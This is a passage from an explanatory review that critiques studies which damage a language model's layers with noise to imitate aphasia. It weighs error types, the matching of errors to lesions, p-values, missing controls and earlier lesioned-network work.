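The models' column depends on which settings the researchers chose, and a sweep with gentler noise would probably contain fewer invented words. This may partly explain why the preprint, which included gentle noise, found semantic and unrelated errors at moderate damage instead. The different scoring programs may also have contributed. Still, semantic errors are rarer in the follow-up than expected from the preprint, making up 4% of the models' errors and just over 2% of all their answers.

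### Errors by layer

The type of error also depends on which layer the researchers damage. In the preprint, semantic errors peaked when the noise was in about layers 8 to 20, which the team takes as consistent with earlier evidence that the middle layers encode meaning. Layers 1 to 5 were more robust, and the team suggests that they may be partly redundant or less critical for the two tests.

The same university's other two studies of this model give a different picture:

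| Study | Damage to early layers | Most semantic errors | Most neologisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridriksson and colleagues | layers 1–5 fairly robust | about layers 8–20 | – |
| Desai and colleagues | layers 1–9 lead to no response | layers 17–29 | layers 9–21 |
| Yang and colleagues | layers 0–9 mostly lead to no response | layers 17–29 | about layers 28–39 |

The preprint and the follow-up disagree about the early layers. The follow-up numbers the layers from 0 instead of 1, but that difference is too small to matter here. Yang and colleagues found that the model got 20% of the pictures right on average with damage in the first layer, and 72% with damage in the last.

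Differences in noise level may explain some of this. More than half of the preprint's levels are at or below 1.0, while all of the follow-up's are above it. Early layers might withstand mild noise but collapse under strong noise. However, the follow-up found that early layers broke down at lower severity than late ones, so they don't seem especially resistant to noise.

Which weights received the noise may also matter. Each layer's attention weights belong to 40 heads that work in parallel. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that researchers can remove most of a model's heads with little loss. If the preprint's noise went only into the attention weights, as one sentence in its supplement implies, the damage may have been milder than in the follow-up, which also disturbed the rest of the layer.

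The follow-up seems more reliable on this point because it tested every setting 50 times. Its result also makes sense mechanically, since a fault in the first layer gives every later layer bad input. The poster by Desai and colleagues supports the same conclusion, but it is earlier work by some of the same researchers, so it hardly counts as independent support.

All three studies place semantic errors well away from the first layers, but their ranges overlap only at layers 17 to 20, so "the middle layers" is about as precise as the evidence allows. In the poster, damage near the middle tended to produce words from the same category, such as "goat" for a sheep, while damage in later layers tended to produce words for associated things, such as "wool".

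Neologisms were associated with the middle layers in the poster but with the upper layers in the follow-up. Both studies used the same model, so it's hard to assign neologisms to any particular layers.

### Why errors of sound are rare

Phonemic errors were much less common in the damaged model than in the patients. One of the preprint's two possible explanations is that transformers encode sounds more robustly than people do. This seems unlikely because the model learned from text and has no step at which it assembles sounds.

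The other explanation is tokenization, the division of text into tokens. A person who wants to say "sheep" has to put its sounds in order, and an error at that stage can produce "sheeb" or "sheet". The model may handle common words like "sheep" and "sheet" as separate single tokens, which don't spell out the words' sounds. It learned from the contexts in which words appear, so it represents "sheep" as much closer to "goat" than to "sheet". A small error caused by noise is therefore more likely to produce a word with a related meaning than one with a similar sound.

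The model can still produce invented words, because it builds some words from several tokens. A wrong token in the middle gives a string that isn't a word, and if the other tokens are right, the result may resemble the target word.

Yang and colleagues checked this by rescoring the model's answers with the naming test's rules for similarity of sound. Real words that sounded like the target made up 1.3% of all answers, and invented words that sounded like it made up 7.7%. This roughly matches the tokenization account, which predicts that pieces of the right word often survive but that the model seldom turns them into a different real word with a similar sound.

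The 7.7% figure depends on loose rules, under which an invented word can qualify by sharing only its first or last sound with the target. Only about a third of the invented words, or 2.7% of all answers, kept at least half of the target's sounds. The 2.7% is the better comparison because the preprint calls an answer phonemic only if at least half of it overlaps with the target. Adding the real words brings the total to about 4%. Formal errors alone made up about 12% of the answers from patients in the follow-up.

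Yang and colleagues looked separately at patients whose main error was formal. These patients made formal errors on an average of 67 of the 175 pictures, or 38%. The model reached only about 8%, even with damage to its most susceptible layer. Adding more noise doesn't help, since the share of invented words that resemble the target falls steadily as σ rises. The follow-up suggests that a model that worked with units smaller than words might come closer.

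### Why a damaged model gives no answer

A patient who says nothing may understand the task and be searching hard for the word, but Fridriksson and colleagues think the model often gives no response for a different reason.

A language model cannot fail to produce a word in quite the same way a person can, because it always selects some token. If the answer is blank, the model has selected something that isn't a word, such as a space or the marker that ends a text. The preprint suggests that the damage may disrupt the token probabilities so much that they no longer depend on the question, or that it may stop the model from starting an answer. In both cases, naming fails because the whole process of writing text has failed.

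The follow-up fits this explanation, since damage to the early layers, which all of the model's processing passes through, mostly led to no response. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also cites work in which damage to a few critical neurons made a model produce only repetitive noise, so a model can evidently stop functioning without losing any particular part of its language.

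The individual answers could help to separate the two kinds of non-response. If a damaged model names the cat but leaves the sheep blank, it is still doing the task and has trouble with certain words. If it leaves every picture and sentence blank, it has probably stopped working as a language model and might be more comparable to an unconscious patient. The error profile counts both as no response, so the similar totals in the follow-up, 42% for patients and 45% for models, are weak evidence that both fail for the same reasons.

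### Patients who matched a damaged model exactly

The team also looked for patients whose results on the ten sentence items were identical to those of a damaged model. It found 88 among the 410 patients (21%), with 78 from one group in its archive and 10 from another. The rate among patients with the necessary data may be higher, since a patient without transcribed errors could hardly match any model. At least 184 patients had that data, so the rate cannot be above 48%.

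"Identical" here means only that the patient and the model had the same number of answers of each type. If a patient gets eight items right, makes a semantic error on the third and leaves the seventh blank, then a model that leaves the first blank, makes a semantic error on the tenth and gets the rest right is an exact match, even though it failed on different items.

With ten items and seven possible results for each (correct or one of six errors), there are 8,008 different sets of totals. If the team had also required the same result on each item, there would have been more than 282 million possible patterns. The team had 7,200 models to compare with each patient, so finding one with the same totals was not especially difficult.

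Some totals are also much more common than others. A patient with mild aphasia may get all ten items right and match the undamaged model, while one with very severe aphasia may answer none and match any model that had collapsed. We learn very little about aphasia from a match at either extreme. The preprint doesn't break down the 88 by score, so it's unclear how many had a mixture of errors that would be hard to match by accident.

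Matching a patient's totals exactly would be far harder on the 175-item naming test, where the same seven categories allow about 45 billion different combinations of totals. A damaged model that did so would be much more impressive.

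## Matching the model's errors to brain damage

The South Carolina team's main result uses brain data, unlike the comparison of scores on ten sentences. The team entered each damaged model's error profile into the equations it had fitted to patients, which gave a predicted brain lesion for that model. It then checked whether the predicted lesion looked like the real lesions of patients who make similar errors.

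### Which damaged models the team kept

The team first discarded damaged models whose error profiles it considered degenerate. These were models for which errors made up less than 2% of answers, that gave no response more than 95% of the time, or whose errors were nearly all of one type. For the last rule, the team used entropy, which measures how evenly the errors are spread over the types. Entropy is 0 bits when all the errors are of one type and 1 bit when they are split equally between two types. The cut-off was 0.4 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8 between two types.

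Of the 7,200 damage conditions, about 1,987 (28%) remained for picture naming and 2,228 (31%) for sentence completion. The "two thirds" in the team's headline result is two thirds of these remaining conditions.

Most of this filtering is sensible. A model that makes no errors has no error profile, and a model that has collapsed completely provides little evidence about the damaged location. The entropy rule is more debatable because it also removes the clearest cases. A damaged model that made 20 semantic errors and one unrelated error would be unusually good evidence that the damaged layer has something to do with meaning. But if the team calculated entropy over the errors alone, as its description suggests, this profile has an entropy of 0.28 bits and the team would have excluded it. On the sentence test, every surviving model must have made at least two errors of different types.

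### From an error profile to a correlation

For each remaining condition, the team put the six error shares into its equations to get a predicted lesion. The equations don't include the layer or the noise, so two models with the same error profile get the same predicted lesion even if the team damaged the first layer of one and the last layer of the other.

The team then identified the five patients whose error profiles were closest to the model's (the error-matched patients). It averaged their real lesion loads in each region and calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and the prediction. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly across the regions, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

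For comparison, the team drew 2,000 random sets of five patients for each condition, ignoring the patients' errors, and correlated each set's average lesion with the same prediction. A condition counted as a success if the matched patients' correlation was higher than this random baseline.

Here is the whole calculation with three regions and two error types. All the numbers are invented. A damaged model makes semantic errors on 30% of the items and phonemic errors on 10%, and the equations are:

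*frontal load = 0.05 + 0.5 × phonemic share*

*upper temporal load = 0.10 + 0.2 × semantic share + 0.4 × phonemic share*

*lower temporal load = 0.15 + 0.5 × semantic share*

They predict lesion loads of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. To find similar patients, the researchers take the difference in each error share, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A patient with 27% semantic and 14% phonemic errors is at a distance of 0.05 from the model, and one with 10% and 25% is at a distance of 0.25, so the first is a much better match. Suppose the researchers find the five closest patients and also draw one random set:

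| Region | Predicted lesion load | Average of five matched patients | Average of five random patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Upper temporal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lower temporal | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with prediction | – | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The gain over this random set is 0.47. With 2,000 random sets, the baseline might be 0.60, which would reduce the gain to 0.37. The matched patients have more total damage than the equations predicted, but this doesn't affect the correlation, which measures only the pattern of damage across regions.

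The random baseline is essential because a high correlation can arise without any similarity between the errors. Most strokes that cause aphasia affect the same arterial territory, so the average lesions of any two groups of patients tend to look alike. The equations also predict lesions close to the average. The preprint shows one naming condition with a correlation of 0.97 (layer 25, 60% of units, σ = 1.6) and another with 0.08 (layer 33, 50%, σ = 1.6), but we can conclude little from these figures without knowing what random patients would have scored.

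Fridriksson and colleagues chose five patients because one person's unusual stroke could dominate the average of a smaller group, while a larger group would include people with rather different kinds of aphasia. They acknowledge that other ways of matching patients or measuring similarity might give different results.

The choice of distance measure probably matters. The measure uses the raw error shares, so common errors count for more than rare ones. For example, a model might give no response to 40% of the items and make semantic errors on another 10%. One patient also leaves 40% unanswered, but makes phonemic errors on 10% and no semantic errors. Another leaves only 25% unanswered and, like the model, makes semantic errors on 10%. The first patient is at a distance of 0.14 and the second at 0.15, so the model is matched to the first, whose spoken errors are of the wrong kind. Since giving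 no answer is the most common error on both tests, the matching may depend largely on how often people fail to answer.

### Match rates and gains

The main results are as follows:

| | Picture naming | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Damage conditions tested | 1,987 | 2,228 |
| Conditions above the random baseline | 1,333 (67.1%) | 1,522 (68.3%) |
| Median gain in correlation | 0.073 | 0.081 |
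| Mean gain in correlation | 0.013 | 0.071 |

A damaged model counts as a success if its matched patients did better than the baseline by any amount, even if the difference wasn't statistically significant. The team also calculated a p-value for each condition, which is the share of random sets that beat the matched patients. By chance alone, about 5% of the conditions should have a p-value below 0.05. The preprint doesn't report how many did, which would be more informative than the 67%.

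The gains are small. If random patients had a correlation of 0.50 with the prediction, a gain of 0.073 would raise it to 0.573, and the variation between regions that the two lists share would rise from 25% to 33%. Naming's mean gain of 0.013 would raise the shared variation to 26%.

For naming, the mean gain (0.013) is less than a fifth of the median (0.073) because a minority of the conditions had losses large enough to cancel most of the gains. Half of the conditions gained at least 0.073, so the gains add up to at least 72. The mean implies that gains minus losses came to only about 26, so the losses add up to at least 46. These losses came from 654 conditions, which makes the average loss at least 0.07. It was probably larger, because this calculation assumes the smallest gains that fit the median. If the successful conditions gained 0.10 on average, the others lost about 0.16.

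When a naming condition failed, its patients tended to be a much worse match than people picked at random. The preprint calls the mean improvement "modest" and emphasises how consistent the positive differences were, but a third of the conditions had negative differences, and these were larger. For sentence completion, the mean and median are close and this problem doesn't arise.

The shape of the naming results also raises a doubt about the 67%. The baseline seems to be an average over the 2,000 random sets, judging by how little it varies in the preprint's figure. If so, the success rate to expect by chance isn't necessarily 50%. Correlations can't exceed 1, so when they are high, their distribution often has a long lower tail, which puts more than half of the values above the average.

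Suppose two thirds of the random sets correlate with a prediction at 0.6 and the rest at 0.3, for an average of 0.5. A random set of five patients would beat that baseline 67% of the time, with a median gain of 0.1 and a mean gain of zero. The real distributions are unlikely to be this lopsided, but the team did find a median well above a near-zero mean for naming, so part of the 67% may come from comparing single values with an average.

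The mean gain doesn't have this problem, because random sets should have a mean gain of zero however lopsided their correlations are. By that measure, the evidence is much better for sentence completion than for naming, even though their match rates are almost the same.

Fridriksson and colleagues also consider the sentence result stronger. They suggest that a sentence allows fewer plausible answers, which makes the errors less variable, whereas a naming error can arise at several stages. They infer that errors on the sentence test reflect brain anatomy more directly. This is hard to reconcile with their own patient data, where the equations predicted lesions less accurately from the sentence test than from naming. If sentence errors did reflect anatomy more directly, one would expect that advantage to appear first in the patients.

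### The two streams

The team also checked whether different errors led to predictions of damage in different parts of the brain. For each condition, it took the average predicted lesion load in the ventral regions and subtracted the average in the dorsal regions. A higher value means relatively more predicted damage in the ventral stream.

The team then ranked the conditions by how much semantic errors outweighed phonemic ones, and compared the top 200 with the bottom 200. The top 200 had more ventral predictions on both tests. The difference was 0.027 for naming and 0.056 for sentence completion, or about 3 and 6 percentage points of lesion load. Relative to the spread within the groups (Cohen's d), the differences were 1.37 and 3.38, which are very large by the usual standards. The team also shuffled the conditions between the groups 50,000 times and got a p-value of 0.00002, about the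 smallest possible with that many shuffles.

These statistics look impressive, but the equations make a result like this almost inevitable. Take the toy equations again, treating the lower temporal region as ventral and the frontal region as dorsal. Subtracting one equation from the other gives:

*ventral minus dorsal = 0.10 + 0.5 × (semantic share − phonemic share)*

A profile with 30% semantic and 10% phonemic errors gets 0.20, and one with the shares swapped gets 0. The result is the same whether the profile comes from a patient, a language model or random numbers. The team's full equations have 24 regions and six error types, so other errors can shift the result a little, but the ventral–dorsal index is still a weighted sum of the error shares, with weights already fixed from the patient data. Since the team chose the two groups because their semantic and phonemic shares differed, their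 indices were bound to differ too, provided the patient data show the usual division between the streams.

The shuffling test doesn't resolve this, because it shows only that the two groups differ by more than chance would produce. That was to be expected, since the team selected the groups from opposite ends of a ranking. The preprint describes the comparison as a sensitivity analysis but gives no result for all the conditions together.

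Fridriksson and colleagues concede most of the point. They write that the patients' errors already reflected the two streams, so the division in the predicted lesions may be "inherited from the training data" instead of coming from the language model. They still maintain that the model's errors have enough structure to make the projection onto the brain meaningful. That is true in the limited sense that some damaged models make relatively more semantic errors than others, but one can see this from the errors without any brain data.

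The phonemic half of the result has a further weakness. In November, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared the same model's errors with those of 88 patients, picture by picture, in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*. Their group included several members of Fridriksson's team. Because the model never assembles sounds, Yang's group predicted that its sound-based errors would fall on different pictures from the patients'.

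The correlation between the model's and the patients' formal errors across the 175 pictures was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. It was 0.32 for semantic errors and 0.35 for invented words that resemble the target. The preprint's phonemic category combines these invented words with formal errors, so it does include some human-like errors. But the equations predict dorsal damage for a "phonemic" model because patients who make such errors tend to have damage to a system for producing speech sounds, which the language model doesn't have.

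### Would an invented error profile pass?

The same difficulty affects the main result, though less obviously. The team estimated each damaged model's lesion in two ways. The equations estimate the average lesion of patients with a given error profile by fitting a straight-line relationship to all the patients. The five matched patients give another estimate of that average, based on people with nearly the same profile. Both estimates come from the same group of about 200 people, so they should agree to some extent for any error profile that patients actually have.

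If someone made up an error profile with 15% semantic errors, 5% phonemic errors and 30% no-responses, the equations would return a lesion typical of patients with that mixture. The five patients with the closest profiles would have roughly the same mixture, so their lesions should resemble the predicted lesion more than random patients' lesions do. The made-up profile would then count as a success, even though no language model was involved.

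The team also fitted the final equations to all the patients, including the five it later used for comparison, which is a more direct overlap. This is probably a minor issue, because each equation has seven numbers fitted to about 200 patients, and any five of them are unlikely to have much influence. Leaving the matched patients out of the fitting would remove this overlap but not the main problem, because new patients would presumably show the same relationship between errors and lesions.

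The authors answer this kind of objection in advance. They say the method does not guarantee alignment, so the correspondence is an empirical finding. They are right that the procedure can fail, as it did in about a third of the conditions. A damaged model might also make mixtures of errors that no patient makes. Even the most similar patients would then have quite different error profiles, the equations would be extrapolating, and the two estimates might well disagree. The success rate is therefore some evidence that the model's error profiles are in the human range.

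But even genuine patient profiles would fail quite often, because the average of five people is noisy, so failures don't show that success depends on the model resembling a patient. In the region that the equations predict best for naming, individual variation alone would typically put that average off the prediction by about three quarters of the spread of the predictions. In the other regions, the noise is larger relative to the signal. A success rate of two thirds might therefore be what any plausible error profile achieves with these equations and these patients, or it might be better or worse than that. The preprint has no control for checking this.

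The group later ran a related control, though for error profiles instead of lesions. In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues drew five damaged models at random and checked whether any of them came close to a given patient's naming profile. "Close" meant within the normal variation between two sessions of the same test. They then did the same with five invented profiles, and repeated the whole exercise 50,000 times:

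| Closeness required | Real damaged models | Invented profiles |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 7 categories | 62.7% of patients | 63.4% of patients |
| At least 6 of 7 categories | 34.9% of patients | 25.8% of patients |

The invented profiles did as well as the damaged models on the easier criterion and nine percentage points worse on the harder one. That difference is real, but the invented profiles still came fairly close without using a language model.

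How we should interpret the nine points depends on how Yang and colleagues made the invented profiles, which they describe in two different ways. According to the main text, they drew each category separately, which removes any relationship between the categories. A profile made this way might have so many correct answers and no-responses that they add up to more than the number of pictures in the test, so it would be easy to beat. According to the supplement, they preserved the averages and the correlations between categories, which is a much fairer comparison. Either way, the control doesn't cover the predicted lesions, so we don't know the corresponding figure for the preprint's 67%.

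### Severity as an alternative explanation

Even if the damaged models' profiles do better than invented ones, the match could come from the severity of the damage rather than its location. Random sets include people with very mild and very severe aphasia. Error matching removes most of these extremes, leaving patients who make roughly as many errors as the damaged model.

Patients with similar severity tend to have strokes of similar size. The correlation ignores the overall amount of damage, but the pattern of damage across regions also changes with size. A small stroke may damage only two or three of the 24 regions, while a large one damages most of the artery's territory. Matching on severity alone could therefore produce more similar patterns than choosing patients at random, even if the type of error didn't matter.

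The team could test this by drawing its random sets from patients who make about as many errors as the model. If the matched patients still did better than these sets, the advantage would have to come from the mixture of errors. This change to the existing analysis would be simple, and it seems the most urgent one for the claim that errors show where the damage is.

### The p-values

The preprint reports very small p-values for its match rates, 5.23 × 10⁻²⁴ for naming and 1.25 × 10⁻⁶⁸ for sentence completion. They come from a binomial test, which treats each condition as a fair coin toss and calculates the probability of getting at least this many successes.

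Repeating the calculation from the published counts for sentence completion gives a probability of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶⁸ for 1,522 or more successes in 2,228 coin tosses, as reported. For naming, the probability of 1,333 or more successes in 1,987 tosses is about 10⁻⁵³, but the published value is 10⁻²⁴. That value would fit about 1,217 successes (61%), or a success rate of 67% in about 850 conditions.

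This discrepancy may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis. The abstract also gives the sentence result as *p* < 10⁻⁶¹, which is correct but an odd way to round 10⁻⁶⁸. Or the test may have counted something else, since the methods section refers to an excess of significant conditions, while the results section gives the number of all conditions above the baseline. The discrepancy doesn't favour the team, because the published p-value is weaker than the one its counts imply, but at least one number in the naming result is wrong or mislabelled.

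A second test in the preprint, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, also takes the size of each gain or loss into account. Its p-value is 6.93 × 10⁻²⁶ for naming and 2.62 × 10⁻⁹² for sentence completion. Considering size makes the naming result much weaker and the sentence-completion result stronger than in the recalculated binomial tests. This fits the earlier finding that the naming conditions had relatively large losses.

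However, none of these p-values can be taken at face value, because the conditions aren't independent. They all use the same language model, equations and group of patients. Raising the noise in a layer from 1.5 to 1.6 will often produce a similar mixture of errors, a similar predicted lesion and some of the same matched patients.

The repeated use of the same patients is probably the most serious limitation. The naming analysis matches five patients to each condition, which fills 9,935 places from a pool of 214 people, so the average patient appears 46 times. The average for sentence completion is 61. Some patients will appear far more often because their error profiles resemble those of many damaged models. If one of them has an unusual lesion, it could affect the results for hundreds of conditions.

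The sentence test also has only ten items, so different damaged models can easily have the same profile. For example, all models with seven correct answers, two semantic errors and one no-response share a profile. They get the same predicted lesion and, unless the team breaks ties at random, the same five patients, so they will almost always succeed or fail together. The 2,228 conditions probably contain far fewer distinct profiles, and a common one that happens to succeed may add dozens of successes to the total.

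If the naming conditions amounted to only 40 independent observations, one for each layer, a success rate of 67% would mean 27 out of 40, which has a p-value of about 0.02. The 40 is only an illustration, and the true number might be higher or lower, but the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on it. Adding more noise levels to the sweep would make the published p-values smaller without adding much information.

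A better analysis would treat the choice of patients as the source of uncertainty. The team could repeatedly draw new samples from its patients, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and rerun the fitting and matching on each sample. If the success rate stayed near 67%, we could be fairly confident that it doesn't depend on a few individuals. The researchers would also have to repeat the damage using different randomly chosen units, as Yang and colleagues did.

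### Controls that would decide the question

The most useful control would be to run the entire procedure, from the filters to the comparison with 2,000 random sets, on invented profiles. These profiles should have the same accuracy as the damaged models and similar average shares of each error type. If the invented profiles succeeded 67% of the time, the match would show only that the patients' errors and lesions are consistent with each other. If they succeeded 55% of the time, the damaged model would be contributing something worth identifying.

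A crude program could serve the same purpose. It might name each picture correctly with a certain probability, and otherwise pick a related word from a database, scramble a few letters or leave a blank. It would produce every major type of error without processing language. If its errors matched patients' lesions as well as the damaged transformer's did, the transformer's match would be no evidence that transformers break down like brains.

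The researchers could also estimate an upper benchmark by leaving out one real patient at a time, treating that person's error profile as if it came from a damaged model, and seeing how often these profiles passed. Without that benchmark, we don't know whether the damaged model's 67% is close to the best possible result or far below it. The model would look very human by this measure if real patients passed 70% of the time, but not if they passed 95% of the time.

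It would also help to divide the patients into two groups, fit the equations to one and look for matches in the other. That would deal with the direct overlap between the two estimates. Invented profiles might still pass, for the reason given above, so the other controls would still be needed.

These controls would improve the existing comparison, but none of them accounts for which items the damaged model got wrong. Yang and colleagues' picture-by-picture study does, and some of its methods would be useful here. They stated in advance which error types should correspond and which should not, and they tested whether the model's errors could predict how difficult patients would find pictures left out of the fitting. The correlation was modest at 0.30, but it was higher than expected by chance (*p* = 0.04), and comparing patients with other patients could not have produced it.

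The team could also combine the two language tests, predicting one lesion from a damaged model's naming errors and another from the sentence errors of a model with the same damage. If the two lesions were in the same place more often than for two models of equal severity with different damage, this would suggest that the location of the damage in the model matters. Neither test alone can show this, because the procedure predicts the lesion from the errors alone, without using information about which layer was damaged.

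Fridriksson and colleagues propose a test in the reverse direction, in which researchers would start with patients and search for the damaged models whose errors are most similar to theirs. If patients with trouble finding meanings consistently matched models damaged in the middle layers, and patients with trouble assembling sounds matched models damaged in other layers, this would be evidence that the model's organisation resembles the brain's. The researchers would have to rule out severity as an explanation here too, because damage to an easily disrupted layer will tend to match severely affected patients whatever the layer's function.

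## Imitating individual patients and types of aphasia

Long before large language models existed, psychologists looked for damaged networks that matched particular patients, using small networks they had designed themselves. Since 2025, several groups have tried damaging language models, some to imitate individual patients and others to imitate the classic types of aphasia.

### Damaged networks in the 1990s

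Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice's *Lesioning an attractor network* (1991) deals with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. A person with deep dyslexia may read the word "peach" aloud as "apricot". Hinton and Shallice trained a network to turn the spelling of 40 short words into features of their meaning. Feedback connections pulled any roughly correct set of features towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Hinton and Shallice then damaged one part of the network at a time by removing units, cutting connections or adding noise to the connections.

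After such damage, the network sometimes settled on the meaning of the wrong word. Given "cat", it might choose "dog" (a related word), "cot" (a similar spelling) or "rat" (both). Patients with deep dyslexia make all of these errors, which had seemed to require separate injuries to the processing of letters and of meaning. A single injury almost anywhere in the network was enough to produce them all. Even damage close to the part of the network that represents meaning caused some errors based purely on spelling.

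Hinton and Shallice knew exactly which part of their network handled letters and which handled meaning, but the kinds of error it made still didn't show which part they had damaged. This suggests that it may be hard to work out the location of damage from the errors.

Gary Dell, Myrna Schwartz and colleagues modeled picture naming in *Lexical access in aphasic and nonaphasic speakers* (1997). Their network had three levels, for features of meaning, words and speech sounds. Activation started at the features of the pictured object, spread to the words and sounds, and flowed back again. To imitate a patient, they changed only the strength of the connections and the speed at which activation faded, each set to a single value for the whole network. Weak connections led mainly to nonwords and unrelated words, because activation at one level had less effect on the others. Fast fading led to more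 errors that resembled the target word in meaning or sound.

Dell's group fitted these two numbers to 21 patients' results on the Philadelphia Naming Test, the same 175-picture test that the South Carolina team uses. The group then used the fitted numbers to successfully predict results it hadn't used in the fitting, such as how well the patients could repeat single words.

In 2013, Dell, Schwartz and others fitted a later version of the network to 103 people with aphasia after a stroke. They then used brain scans to look for regions where damage was associated with low values of each of its parameters, such as the strength of the connections between words and sounds. They called this lesion-parameter mapping.

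### The claim to be first

According to Europa Press, Fridriksson described his team's paper as the first to use the methods of clinical neurology "in this way". The claim is wrong if read broadly, because by 2013 researchers had already damaged a network, compared its errors with those of patients on a clinical naming test, and related the damage to scans of the patients' brains.

Other researchers had damaged language models and compared them with people with aphasia before the South Carolina team did. The review *AI and Aphasia in the Digital Age* (2024) suggested using AI to model how damage to specific brain regions affects grammar. *Emergent modularity in large language models*, a preprint of early 2025, simulated aphasia by damaging layers of models that handle both images and text. In August 2025, Wang, Sun and colleagues compared their model with transcripts of patients' speech in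 *Bridging Brains and Models*. Desai and colleagues, at Fridriksson's own university, presented their poster that September. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a written version of a clinical aphasia test in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, which came out in January 2026, a month before Fridriksson's preprint.

The preprint does seem to be new in a narrower sense. Earlier comparisons between language models and patients relied on what people said or wrote, without brain scans. Dell's group did use scans, but the researchers had built levels for meaning and sound into their network. Unlike any earlier study described here, Fridriksson and colleagues took a general-purpose language model not designed to explain aphasia, translated its errors into predicted brain damage, and compared the predictions with real lesions. Unfortunately, this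 is also the step that most needs better controls.

### A damaged model for each patient

The South Carolina follow-up is closer to Dell's work than to the preprint. Yang and colleagues started with 278 patients and, for each one, searched all 200,000 of their damaged models for a match. These models were 50 random versions of each of 4,000 settings.

The researchers compared totals on the naming test in seven categories (correct answers and six types of error). They accepted a difference of up to two standard deviations of the variation between sessions, which they estimated from 156 people who had taken the test twice.

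This is a sensible way to set a tolerance, but the result is generous. The tolerance is about 16 of the 175 pictures for correct answers and about 23 for invented words. The average patient produced 14 invented words, so a model that produced anywhere from 0 to 37 would match that patient in this category. Mixed errors are so rare (1.6 per patient on average) that most models probably match most patients on them. The seven totals also have to add up to 175, so they aren't independent tests.

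For 272 of the 278 patients (97.8%), the search found a damaged model that matched in at least six of the seven categories, and for 221 (79.5%) it found one that matched in all seven. Every patient's best match agreed in at least four. More severely affected patients tended to match models with more noise in a larger share of the layer, as one would hope.

The damaged model seldom makes formal errors, but four of the six patients without a close match made mainly errors of this kind, on an average of 113 pictures. In the earlier poster, which used eight categories and 81 patients, Desai and colleagues could match formal errors for only about 70% of patients, compared with over 95% for each of the other categories.

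The rule of six categories out of seven hides part of this problem. About 68 of the 278 patients (24.5%) made mainly formal errors, but only four of them count as unmatched. Because the rule allows one category to be wrong, a model can count as a close match even if it almost never makes the patient's main type of error. The stricter rule doesn't allow this, and 57 patients fail it. Most of them may well be patients who made mainly formal errors, so the stricter rule's 79.5% seems a better summary than 97.8%.

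Even a perfect match on this test would cover only part of a person's aphasia. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 382 stroke survivors in which naming alone missed about 37% of the patients who had trouble with repetition and comprehension.

### Would the search find a match for anyone?

With 200,000 damaged models to choose from, a good match may not be very surprising. The follow-up's results depend strongly on how many models the researchers compared with each patient:

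| Damaged models per patient | Match in at least 6 categories | Match in all 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 13.4% | – |
| 5, picked at random | 34.9% | – |
| 4,000 (one version of each setting) | 90.9% | 65.9% |
| 200,000 (50 versions of each setting) | 97.8% | 79.5% |

A damaged model picked at random, without being fitted to anyone, closely matches about 13.4% of patients. Five random models matched 35% of patients. They would have matched 51% if every patient had the same 13.4% chance, so some patients must be much easier to match than others. But a large search can match the difficult patients too. If only one damaged model in 1,000 resembled a certain patient, and the models were independent, a search through 4,000 would still find a match 98% of the time.

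Yang and colleagues account for the size of the search in their control, which gives the models and the invented profiles five draws each. But they also argue that the 97.8% can't be a coincidence because it is far above the match rates in that control. This argument compares the best of 200,000 models with the best of five. One of their p-values (1.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸) is even less informative, because it compares the best of 200,000 with a single random draw. A fair test of the 97.8% would also search through 200,000 invented profiles. That figure would be evidence against coincidence if those profiles matched 60% of the patients, but not if they matched 99%.

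The researchers took one useful step against overfitting by looking at the median result of the 50 versions, instead of the best one, at the setting chosen for each patient. The share of patients with a close match fell from 97.8% to 55.8%, and the share with a match in all seven categories from 79.5% to 37.4%.

That drop changes how we should read the claim that "only three" parameters can reproduce nearly every patient. The random draw acts as a fourth parameter, because the search also selects favorable draws. Even at the setting with the best median for each patient, only 59.4% had a close match. For the other 113, no combination of layer, share and noise typically gave a close match, so success depended on a lucky draw.

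Different damage can also produce the same profile. For six example patients, the researchers compared the setting with the best single version and the setting with the best median. Both reproduced the patient's errors in at least six categories, but they always differed in at least one of the three parameters. One patient matched damage to 10% of layer 10 and also damage to 30% of layer 34. The 10% setting is about the lightest in the search, so this patient presumably had mild aphasia, which a little damage almost anywhere could reproduce. For three of the others, the two layers were one to three apart, and for the last two they were five and eight apart. The layer may therefore be roughly identifiable in some patients, but six people are too few to say how many.

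Another check suggests that it makes little difference which units within a layer the researchers damage. They got a close match for 58.3% of patients when they damaged the units that responded most distinctively to the test pictures, and for 59.4% when they damaged a random set of the same size.

Yang and colleagues call the three parameters a compact description of where a patient's errors lie in the model's range, and say that matching outputs don't imply matching mechanisms. That seems right. We would learn nothing from the search's success with patients if it could match every possible profile, but its failures on formal errors show that it can't.

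The best way to address the problem of flexible fitting is still to fit the model on some data and predict other data, as Dell's group did in 1997. The researchers could choose a damaged model using a patient's answers to half of the pictures, then test whether it predicts the error totals on the other half better than models chosen for other patients do. This test would be fairly easy, since both halves measure the same ability. A harder test would be to choose the model by naming and predict the patient's sentence completion or repetition. Such predictions are more important here than they were for Dell's group, because searching through 200,000 models leaves more room to overfit than adjusting two numbers.

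### Damaging experts to imitate two types of aphasia

The two studies led by Yifan Wang at the University of Manchester aim to imitate types of aphasia rather than individual patients. In Broca's aphasia, speech is slow and halting, with simplified grammar, while comprehension is relatively good. In Wernicke's aphasia, speech flows easily but often makes little sense. These are the best-known types, but many patients have neither. *Evaluating the utility of large language models* (Cong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 279 people, of whom 21% had Broca's aphasia and 9% had Wernicke's.

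The August 2025 study used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 1,024 subnetworks, called experts. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 experts and a small router that sends each token to eight of them. Wang and colleagues chose this design because experts can specialise during training, so they resemble brain regions more closely than the parts of a layer that all work on every token.

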